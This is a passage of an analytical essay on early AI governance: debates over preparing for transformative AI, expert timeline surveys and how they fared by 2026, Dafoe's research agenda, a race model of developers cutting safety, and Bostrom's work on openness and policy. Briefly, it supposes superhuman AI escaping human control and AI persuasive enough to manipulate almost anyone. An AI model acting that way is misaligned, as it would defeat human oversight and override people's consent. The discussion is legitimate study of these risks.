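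Dafoe and Russell had made a similar argument three years earlier in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Oren Etzioni. In Etzioni's survey of AI researchers, 67.5% expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, which he treated as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell answered that, by the same reasoning, people should also ignore the worst risks of climate change. They also recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

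These replies answer the claim that a distant problem can wait well, but they are less effective against Ng's other claim, that he could not see how to work on the problem productively. Astronomers who find an asteroid know its path, its date of arrival and the relevant physics, while in 2016 nobody knew the equivalent facts about transformative AI. The story of Rutherford shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong in dismissing a technology, but one case can't show how often this happens.

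The two sides were closer in practice than they sounded. At a conference in March 2016, Ng said that he did not object to committees studying the question but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016). *Book Review* (2020), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex about Russell's *Human Compatible*, repeats a joke that ends Russell's chapter on the debate. In the joke, sceptics and believers both think that a couple of bright people should start on the early parts of the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and they differ only in which point they emphasise. Long-term AI policy also employed so few people that it was hard to argue it was taking much away from the study of unemployment.

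### Could early work be futile?

Karnofsky had once given a lot of weight to the objection that Ng left unanswered. He had thought transformative AI would use methods so different that earlier technical work would have little bearing on it. He changed his mind partly because he came to think there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, in which case the methods of 2016 might still matter. Talking to researchers also changed his mind, because they could name problems worth solving whenever transformative AI arrived, such as how to make a system detect that its surroundings differ from those it was trained in.

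Policy work had no such list of technical problems. Karnofsky wanted institutions to consider several scenarios, work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond to each, and look for signs that one was becoming more likely. He suggested starting with nearer-term questions, such as the misuse of drones and surveillance. Brundage told Wiblin in an interview that he was not trying to predict exactly what would happen and when, and that knowing what was technically possible was often enough. Governments could, for example, pick what he called the "low hanging fruit" of hiring staff who understood AI, who would be useful in almost any future.

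The other answer was to invest in people. Dewey asked his audience to imagine two worlds in which transformative AI arrives. In one, it comes as something of a surprise, and few people have spent their careers on the problem. In the other, professional fields have existed for some time, and their members have been criticising one another's work. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second world. He added that if the technical problems turned out to be easier than expected, building a research field unnecessarily would be a fairly pleasant mistake.

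This argument is persuasive up to a point, but it makes the case harder to test. Open Philanthropy could count researchers and grants, and Dewey openly said it relied on the size of the field because it could not measure the field's effect on the future of civilisation. A field can grow for years while studying the wrong things, when the same people could have worked on something else. Dewey also admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure" how to build a field of AI strategy, since no academic discipline already trained people for it. He was much more confident about technical research, where suitable doctoral students already existed.

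### Would society adapt as problems appeared?

People who worry early about AI's problems are part of how society adapts to them. Many people who accept that these problems will be serious still expect society to deal with them as they come. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell quotes, relied on the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Russell replied that such a culture, where it works, consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent it.

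The history of regulation gives Pinker's side more support than Russell allowed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, examines how industrial countries have handled environmental and safety risks since Collingridge wrote. Regulators often start late, but controls have caught up, even after Americans had put millions of polluting cars on the road. Estimated deaths in the United States from the pollution of coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as rules tightened, though a great many people died because of the delay.

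Late regulation succeeds only when the damage builds up without sudden collapse and people can still reverse it. It has also worked best when the mechanism of harm was already familiar, as when a factory uses a new process but emits sulphur dioxide, whose effects chemists know. The article lists harder cases, where the mechanism of harm is new, the danger depends on how people and governments react, or the risk involves "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". AI fits all of these descriptions. Karnofsky ranked the risks in a similar way. He was fairly relaxed about gradual job losses but worried about accidents and misuse that might do permanent harm.

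Russell cited Chernobyl and Fukushima as failures of the culture of safety, but the law review article treats civilian nuclear power as a success, because even Chernobyl, with about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected later ones, killed far fewer people than American coal did each year. The article credits backup safety systems, a small number of plants with competent operators, and a widespread dread of accidents that made strict controls acceptable. If that is right, nuclear power was safe largely because people had worried about rare disasters in advance. Advanced AI had a similar advantage in 2017, when Brundage noted that computing power and talent were concentrated in fairly few organisations.

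Public alarm could also slow the growth of AI, even without an accident. According to Russell, the world added nuclear power capacity between 1991 and 2010 at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl, a drop he blamed on nuclear accidents.

### Publicity and premature regulation

Karnofsky thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, because it would slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, and might drive research abroad or underground. He also worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about misuse, those people would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible. Alarming press coverage could then lead to bad laws, and AI researchers who opposed those laws might refuse to discuss the risks. He believed that efforts to publicise the risks had already contributed to inaccurate reporting.

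He replied that the attention had come anyway. Hasty regulation was already a real possibility, so he wanted to support institutions that could give careful public advice on whether and when governments should act, even if all they did for the foreseeable future was argue against such regulation. Brundage was also wary of governments taking the lead too soon, because they might come to see AI as a security contest and make an arms race more likely. Concerns like these help explain why the early researchers put off most concrete proposals.

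Karnofsky's answer is reasonable, but it does not remove the incentive he identified. An institute that exists to study AI regulation will find it easier to raise money and recruit staff if regulation seems necessary. He proposed to manage this conflict of interest by staying in close touch with leading AI researchers. That would correct technical exaggeration, but many of those researchers worked for companies that had their own interest in light regulation.

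### The argument in 2025

When MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in March 2025, they had less need to persuade people that powerful AI was possible. They wrote that the best language models had gone from barely coherent in 2019 to outscoring experts with doctorates on difficult science questions. They thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not this century and might well begin within a decade, and with odds that high, the case for preparing early no longer has to rest on a small chance of enormous harm.

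Their main opponents expected superintelligence and concluded that the only task is to make sure AI does what people intend. If that fails, nothing else matters, and if it succeeds, AI can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agreed in part, since there is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. But they argued that some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to help, and that some opportunities will have closed by then.

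Speed is central to their case. They expect AI to compress about a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people think no faster than before. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years, so whoever is in charge when the acceleration begins may well stay in charge for most of it.

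Much of this restates Brundage's reasons with better examples, but MacAskill and Moorhouse add a sharper account of why interests become entrenched. Before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China could both gain from a promise to share the results. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to promise to share. But the winner might not keep an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible would be very challenging.

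Karnofsky had concentrated on misuse and accidents. MacAskill and Moorhouse added other things to prepare for, including the seizure of power by whoever controls AI, the legal rights of digital minds, and claims to resources in space. They expect nanotechnology to come late, and they saw limited value in preparing for it now beyond having a few people build up expertise.

Advocates of early preparation argued that waiting for firmer evidence is like waiting until there is smoke in the house to buy home insurance. The comparison is imperfect, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and no one has a similar record for intelligence explosions. They also argued that much of the preparation has little downside if an intelligence explosion never comes. This is true of research and of training civil servants to use AI, but less obviously true of some of their other suggestions,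 such as spreading data centres across democratic countries or slowing AI development through mandatory testing.

One proposal partly avoids Collingridge's dilemma. Governments and companies could agree in advance on a trigger that they would treat as the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, and on rules that would apply only from then on. They would negotiate while their interests were still flexible, and the restrictions would begin only when there was evidence that they were needed. Somebody would still have to measure how much of the research AI was doing, and the companies doing that research would hold most of the data.

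## How soon was transformative AI expected, and how have those forecasts held up?

In May 2016, Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would not lower the figure below 10%. He was highly confident that it would not lower it below 1%. He did not give a date by which he thought transformative AI was more likely than not to arrive, and he warned that any attempt to estimate the odds "may be an entirely futile exercise".

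### How Karnofsky reached 10%

He began with surveys of experts, most of which he thought had serious flaws. He found Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) the most useful. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups when high-level machine intelligence, able to do most human professions, would arrive. One group was a hundred of the most cited living AI researchers, 29 of whom replied.

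| Chance that it exists | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The means are later than the medians because respondents could name any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers raise the average. Müller and Bostrom excluded anyone who ticked "never", so the figures are slightly earlier than they would otherwise be.

Both 10% dates fell within Karnofsky's 20 years, but he gave them little weight. He suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. Their dates would be too early if people who answer such surveys are unusually keen on AI, and too late if they were extrapolating from decades when the field had far less money and far fewer people. He could not tell which error was larger. Trends in computing power helped even less. Affordable computers might already have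 matched the brain's processing power, but that was a poor guide to what AI could do.

Karnofsky relied more on his technical advisers, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. They and three other early-career researchers drew up a list of "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. The list did not look especially long, many of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough, and the group's combined views pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

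Karnofsky admitted that this was thin evidence and did not expect outsiders to find the argument very convincing. Six junior researchers had discussed an unpublished list, and three of them were his close friends. People who have built their careers on a method are also likely to think it will achieve a lot (Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic). In the argument's favour, he could say what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems. He also did not give every exciting technology a 10% chance. He gave meat grown from stem cells at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

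### The 2016 survey

Three days before Karnofsky published his estimate, a team that included Allan Dafoe opened a larger survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and that 352 of them (21%) replied. The team defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

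The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years. Other people, asked for the chance within 40 years, gave a median of 30%, although the first group's answer implies 50%.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a much larger difference. Some respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons and a few other occupations, then estimated when machines could do every occupation. Their median estimate for a 50% chance was 90 years, more than twice as long as for every task. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations. These answers are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

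Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting curves to the responses and combining those curves both require judgement. An official who wanted a single date from the 2016 survey could have quoted 2056, 2106 or, by averaging the curves for all occupations, 2138.

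I would be unwise to plan around any of these dates.

 

### How the milestones turned out

The team also asked about 32 narrower milestones, which are much easier to check. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had met 10 of them by February 2023, when the researchers' forecasts implied about 9. He also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the milestone was met, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, and would have scored worse if their predicted times to every milestone had been multiplied or divided by 1.5.

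Despite this respectable total, AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Forecasts about mathematics have since been much further off. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026.

| Milestone | Even chance by | What happened |
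|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Late: still unmet in February 2023 (Levermore) |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 2022 | Late: still unmet in February 2023 (Levermore) |
| Translate most popular languages about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Unmet in February 2023 (Levermore); very probably met since, as chatbots translate fluently between the major languages |
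| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Early: met by February 2023 (Levermore) |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism checks | 2026 | Unmet in February 2023 (Levermore); chatbots now write such essays, though software may flag them as machine-written |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Over 20 years early, judging by a 94% score in September 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of generally harder problems (Todd) |
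| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 2059 | Proofs over 30 years early (Todd); choosing the theorems is less clearly met, since the best-known results answer questions that people had posed |

The forecasts for mathematics missed by decades, compared with years for games and laundry. One likely reason is that respondents judged tasks by how hard they are for people. Most adults can fold a shirt and very few can prove a new theorem, but a computer can check a proof without handling physical objects. Karnofsky had noticed this problem in his own thinking in 2016. His intuitions about which abilities were mysterious or impressive, such as creativity, lagged far behind his advisers' views of what was hard to build.

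### How later surveys moved

Expert forecasts barely changed for several years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey in which researchers again gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and the 2022 round of the original survey also gave 2060. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and found that the date had jumped to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116, which still left an odd gap of about 70 years between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs.

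Even the revised forecasts were too slow for mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. Experts had also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of a 2025 expert panel gave an 81% chance of it happening by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

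Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, about a third of the score it had reached by September. Forecasters did much better on the economy, where most had correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by then.

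Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. One accurate year doesn't prove them right about 2030, but it is evidence against Karnofsky's worry that enthusiasm makes forecasters expect too much. Since 2016, forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities more than they have overestimated them.

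### Has transformative AI arrived?

Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI has three cases, and AI needs to meet only one.

The first is AI that could do all the scientific work behind a transformative technology. AI has come closest to this in mathematics, but finding proofs is only one part of science, and most technologies also need experiments and equipment. AI research is a better test because AI itself might transform the world. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

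Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this as a sign that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The researchers surveyed in 2016 thought their own job would be among the hardest to automate, and their median estimate was that it would take 50 years to reach an even chance of this. If Lifland and colleagues are right, that estimate was about 40 years too late. But the 2027 forecast implies that companies still needed human researchers in late 2026, so the first case is unmet.

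The second case is AI that could do most of the world's work of 2016, measured by jobs or by wages, without human help and at about the cost of a person. Employment figures are only indirect evidence, because employers may be slow to adopt a machine that could already do the job. Still, Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, and helping with a task is much easier than doing it alone. Much of the world's work in 2016 was also physical, such as farming, building, driving and cleaning. AI has not yet reached the threshold by either measure, though it could do so sooner by wages, since office workers in rich countries earn a large share of the world's pay.

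In the third case, an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons itself causes a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AI can make hacking cheaper or drones deadlier without causing a change that large. No transition on that scale has happened yet, in security or in the economy, so this case has not occurred either.

Transformative AI as defined in 2016 had not arrived by December 2026. Experts do, however, give it a much higher probability than Karnofsky's minimum. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a scale on which electricity ranks as level 8, agriculture as level 9 and the rise of humans as level 10. In spring 2026 its expert panel gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century,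 was 2050, more than 20 years later than Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since the panel's definition requires AI to outperform skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

### What "at least 10%" can be credited with

Karnofsky predicted at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, a period that ends in May 2036. Even then, the outcome will not show whether he was right, because "at least 10%" is compatible with 10%, 50% and 90%, and so cannot be given a Brier score. A forecast of exactly 10% would score 0.81 if transformative AI arrived by the deadline and 0.01 if it did not, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

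He does deserve credit for rejecting the view that the chance was too small to matter. His position was contested in 2016, when officials and prominent researchers were saying that general AI was decades or even centuries away. His claim that further investigation would not lower the figure has also held up well, since most later evidence has pushed estimates upward.

Karnofsky's reasoning about how AI would progress has held up even better. He thought a few general methods might be enough for a very wide range of intellectual work. Todd attributes recent progress to four things: training on more data, further training by trial and error, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets a model carry out long tasks in steps. All four extend deep learning, and the resulting systems can write essays, program computers and prove theorems. The 2016 Stanford panel was wrong to expect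 that each application would need years of specialised research.

A forecast of "at least 10% within 20 years" was enough to justify Open Philanthropy's first grants, since Karnofsky thought a 10% chance already made the problem worth senior staff time. It was much less useful for deciding what to fund, because it is compatible with expecting transformative AI in ten years or in forty. A funder who expects it in forty years can train doctoral students and wait for them to become professors, while one who expects it in ten needs people who can advise a government now.

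## What did the first research agendas ask?

Allan Dafoe tried to list what researchers who took the prospect of transformative AI seriously should study. He drafted his research agenda in July 2017 and published it in August 2018. It ran to just over fifty pages, and he warned that readers might find it a "firehose" of questions. Dafoe wrote mainly for people who already prioritized extreme risks, and he deliberately did not rank the questions. His simplest advice to newcomers was to pick the ideas that appealed to them most and start working furiously.

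Researchers at FHI had already written papers on some of these questions. They had modelled a race between AI developers, asked whether AI research should be open, and listed the features good policy would have if superintelligence were coming.

### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe called the first danger "robust totalitarianism". Dictators have always needed officers and soldiers willing to carry out their orders, and refusals have sometimes stopped them. Autonomous weapons could remove that check, while cheap surveillance, lie detection and automated persuasion could help a regime find its opponents early. He thought democracies might slide into totalitarianism too.

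He also feared war between great powers, possibly nuclear. If a state expects its rival's AI to make a successful first strike possible, it might attack before that AI is ready. War could also start by mistake if AI speeds up a crisis until people can no longer manage it.

The third danger, which Bostrom had made famous, was superhuman AI that does not share human values. Dafoe thought this was much more likely if companies and countries were racing, because safety work probably takes time and money.

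His last danger, the erosion of values through competition, is slower. Each country or company repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately wants and what will keep it competitive. For example, a country might drop its privacy laws because a rival without them is growing faster, then drop something else a few years later, and end up with a result that nobody would have chosen.

Only one of these four dangers requires a machine to escape human control. A dictator's surveillance system may work as the dictator intends, so solving the technical safety problem would leave the other three dangers in place and might make the first one worse. A remedy for one danger can also worsen another. Dafoe pointed out that very effective surveillance could help countries check that others were keeping an agreement on AI, but a totalitarian state would want the same surveillance. He hoped cryptography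 might ease this conflict by letting a computer search encrypted data for evidence of a crime without anyone reading the rest.

### Technical landscape, politics and ideal governance

Dafoe sorted his questions into three clusters and compared the field to planning a new city. Planners have to know the price and strength of steel (the technical landscape), understand what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might harm one another (politics), and draw up a plan for the best city these groups could build together (ideal governance).

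On the technical side, he asked whether AI's important abilities would arrive together, as several had with deep learning, or one at a time. Studying their order would be of little use if they arrived together, but most technologies advance unevenly. He also asked whether AI would favour attack or defence, since a world with several powers is more stable when attacking is harder than defending.

His most useful technical question was probably how much safety would cost. He set out the views he had come across:

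| View | Cost of making advanced AI reliably safe, compared with the cost of building it |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% |
| Medium | 10–100% |
| Hard or nearly impossible | More than 100%, perhaps far more |

Ordinary regulation may well be enough if safety adds 5% to costs, but governments may need to take much more drastic action if it doubles them and a competitor can skip it. People who chose the middle row still disagreed about politics. Some thought companies would be careful for their own sake, as bridge-builders are. Others expected a few accidents to bring lawsuits and better rules, or thought humanity would cope imperfectly, as it had with nuclear weapons. Pessimists doubted that any small accidents would happen before a large one for people to learn from.

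The political questions ranged from elections to arms control. When would a government take control of AI research or make it secret? If countries cut taxes to attract AI companies, how will they pay to support people who lose their jobs? Could personal AI advisers help citizens act together? Dafoe imagined an American who would vote for a third party only if 40% of the electorate agreed to do the same, and software that could check whether that many would agree.

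He also asked what might set off a race. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence already knew about its progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was unimportant. The public was alarmed anyway, and within months the government had reorganised its technology policy. Dafoe thought AlphaGo was the nearest equivalent so far, though mostly in countries such as China and South Korea, where people hold Go in high esteem.

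Dafoe admitted that ideal governance was the least developed cluster. He asked which values people around the world share, and what constitution and voting rules an international AI project should have. He saw a conflict between security, which might require close monitoring of every AI project, and the freedom of people and countries to run their own affairs. He also asked whether countries could commit now to sharing future wealth. In later slides, Dafoe (2019) added a fourth heading, "policy", for the work of turning long-term goals into specific near-term actions.

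### A model of an AI race

Many of Dafoe's questions about races build on a short mathematical paper from five years earlier. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the fastest team wins. They used these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
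- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Since a team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution, *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness.

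Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know these numbers, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The second team can then win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the second team cuts its precautions and wins.

The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. The second team could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3. Winning that way is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so it has no reason to try. The race settles there, and competition from the slower team has led the leader to accept a 40% chance of disaster. In general, when everyone's capability is known, the leader always wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum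 of 1. If enmity rises to 1 in this example, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

The next table averages over all possible capabilities, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *µ* set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
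| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

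Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they do not know how capable any team is, including their own. A team has more to gain from taking risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues thought such ignorance about capability was fairly realistic, since AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

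### What the race model leaves out

The model can at best show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, and even that depends on its assumptions. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or *µ*.

The most important assumption is that the first AI decides the whole outcome, so a losing team gains nothing except whatever comfort it takes in its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that every precaution slows a team down. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that an AI may need some safety to work in the real world at all, in which case a team that dropped every precaution would have nothing to sell. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. An effective regulator could set a minimum level of safety for all teams.

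Other changes to the model would make the outlook worse. The teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, while real developers may underestimate it. The model also includes only one danger, an accident with AI. *AI race*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a race between governments could also make the world less stable and war more likely.

Dafoe asked whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. He called the idea plausible but cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart. The question matters for policy because anyone who thinks a large lead is safer has an argument for helping the leader stay ahead and keeping its research secret.

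Some researchers objected to talking about a race at all. Dafoe cited a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the harmful effects of describing AI development this way. Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped Armstrong and colleagues with their model. Dafoe wrote that governments might start a massively funded race merely because they believed AI had great military potential, whether or not they were right. People who warn about a race may therefore help to cause one. In the model's terms, they could raise enmity, the quantity they most want to lower. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "race" in speeches and headlines, but a weaker reason for researchers to stop studying competition, since companies would still compete if nobody called it a race.

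Dafoe listed four kinds of international body that might prevent a race or end one. The weakest would only set safety standards, which he thought was feasible and almost certainly worth doing. A stronger one would also check whether countries complied and authorise sanctions if they did not. The third would enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would have a monopoly on building the most dangerous AI. American officials proposed a similar monopoly for nuclear materials in 1946, but the plan failed. Dafoe warned elsewhere that successful examples of governing technology are rare, and that lessons from the nuclear age might not transfer well, because AI involves different countries, private companies and broader interests.

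He was fairly pessimistic about whether countries would cooperate, because compliance would be hard to check, a country that cheated could gain a lot, and nobody agreed on what a treaty should contain. He also saw two reasons for hope. The risks might come to look so large that everyone wanted an agreement, and China and the West were on better terms than the rivals in earlier arms races, although their relations have since worsened.

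### Should AI research be open?

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that the best protection against misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, first circulated in 2016, Bostrom examined whether openness was a good idea. He mostly used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly, and his answer depended on how far ahead he looked.

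He thought nearly any increase in openness was good in the short run. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so sharing it lets more people benefit. The gain would be modest because the large companies already published a lot.

Over a somewhat longer period, openness might reduce the profits that pay for research, but Bostrom thought companies would still have reasons to invest. Talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and a company can give an idea away and still profit from something related, such as technical support for free software. His best guess was that a laboratory that chose to be more open would speed up AI, and that faster progress would be good on balance for some time. He was less sure about a law forcing every laboratory to be open.

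He worried about the long run because openness would bring competitors closer together. Suppose a team has a working superintelligent system but needs six more months to make it safe. If a dozen others have the same algorithms, at least one may go ahead without waiting. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. In the race model, openness shrinks the leader's lead. If the lead in the earlier example fell from 0.3 to 0.1, with enmity at 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 70% to 90%.

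Musk's argument had some force, since openness makes it less likely that one small group will keep all the benefits. But Bostrom doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Laboratories that shared code might build systems with the same flaw, and he noted that competition among humans had done little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. He also thought a world with many independent powers might be unable to stop someone from using a cheap and very destructive technology. Openness could still help safety if it let outsiders examine a system, since developers probably deceive themselves more easily about its safety than about its performance.

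Bostrom therefore gave different answers for different kinds of openness:

- Developers should share safety methods freely, as long as this doesn't reveal too much else.
- They should generally be open about their goals and how they are governed, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners.
- Openness about what AI can do has mixed effects. It helps society prepare, but it may intensify a race.
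- Openness about science and code is good early on and may be dangerous near the end.

The last answer suggests that a laboratory should start open and close later. Bostrom saw that if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers disagreed on the question. Many people also had good reason to fear a concentration of power.

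### Policy for a world with superintelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what good policy would look like if superintelligence were coming, without arguing that it was. They used what they called a "vector field" approach to avoid choosing between political ideologies.

In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. In the version used by Bostrom and colleagues, each point is a political position, and the arrow shows how someone who holds that position should change their priorities if superintelligence is on its way. One person may care a lot about economic equality and another very little. Bostrom and colleagues looked for reasons that would move both of them in the same direction, without trying to say who was right. They grouped the resulting desiderata (things to be desired) under four headings.

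| Heading | What policy should aim for |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Steady progress towards the benefits of AI; safety; the ability to stabilise the world if a catastrophe would otherwise follow; little chaos |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone; at least a little generosity; reasonable continuity in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds; control over how many new minds people create |
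| Process | Thinking from first principles; wisdom; speed and decisiveness; adaptability |

The case for universal benefit is that everyone would share the danger if someone built superintelligence, even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that everyone also share the gains. People also have a selfish reason to agree in advance to share them, much like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse later gave for the United States and China. Most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

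"Epsilon-magnanimity" is the idea that a very rich state could do an enormous amount of good with as little as 0.1% of its income, so whether it gives anything matters far more than whether it gives 1% or 10%. Epsilon is the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. Even people who dislike redistribution might accept giving away so little, which makes this a clever way to avoid an old argument. But it depends on growth that may never come, and on the state's rulers caring at least slightly about everyone else.

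In their section on population, Bostrom and colleagues consider what would happen if some computer programs deserved the vote and could copy themselves. The programs could soon outnumber human voters. They saw three options for a democracy: refuse equal votes to some persons, limit how many copies people and programs may make, or let whoever can afford the most copies win elections. Under the first option, a voter might have to share their single vote with any new mind they create, so that copying brings no extra power.

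On process, they worried that AI might become persuasive enough to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Consent would then no longer show that a deal was fair, and people might need an AI adviser of their own before signing a contract.

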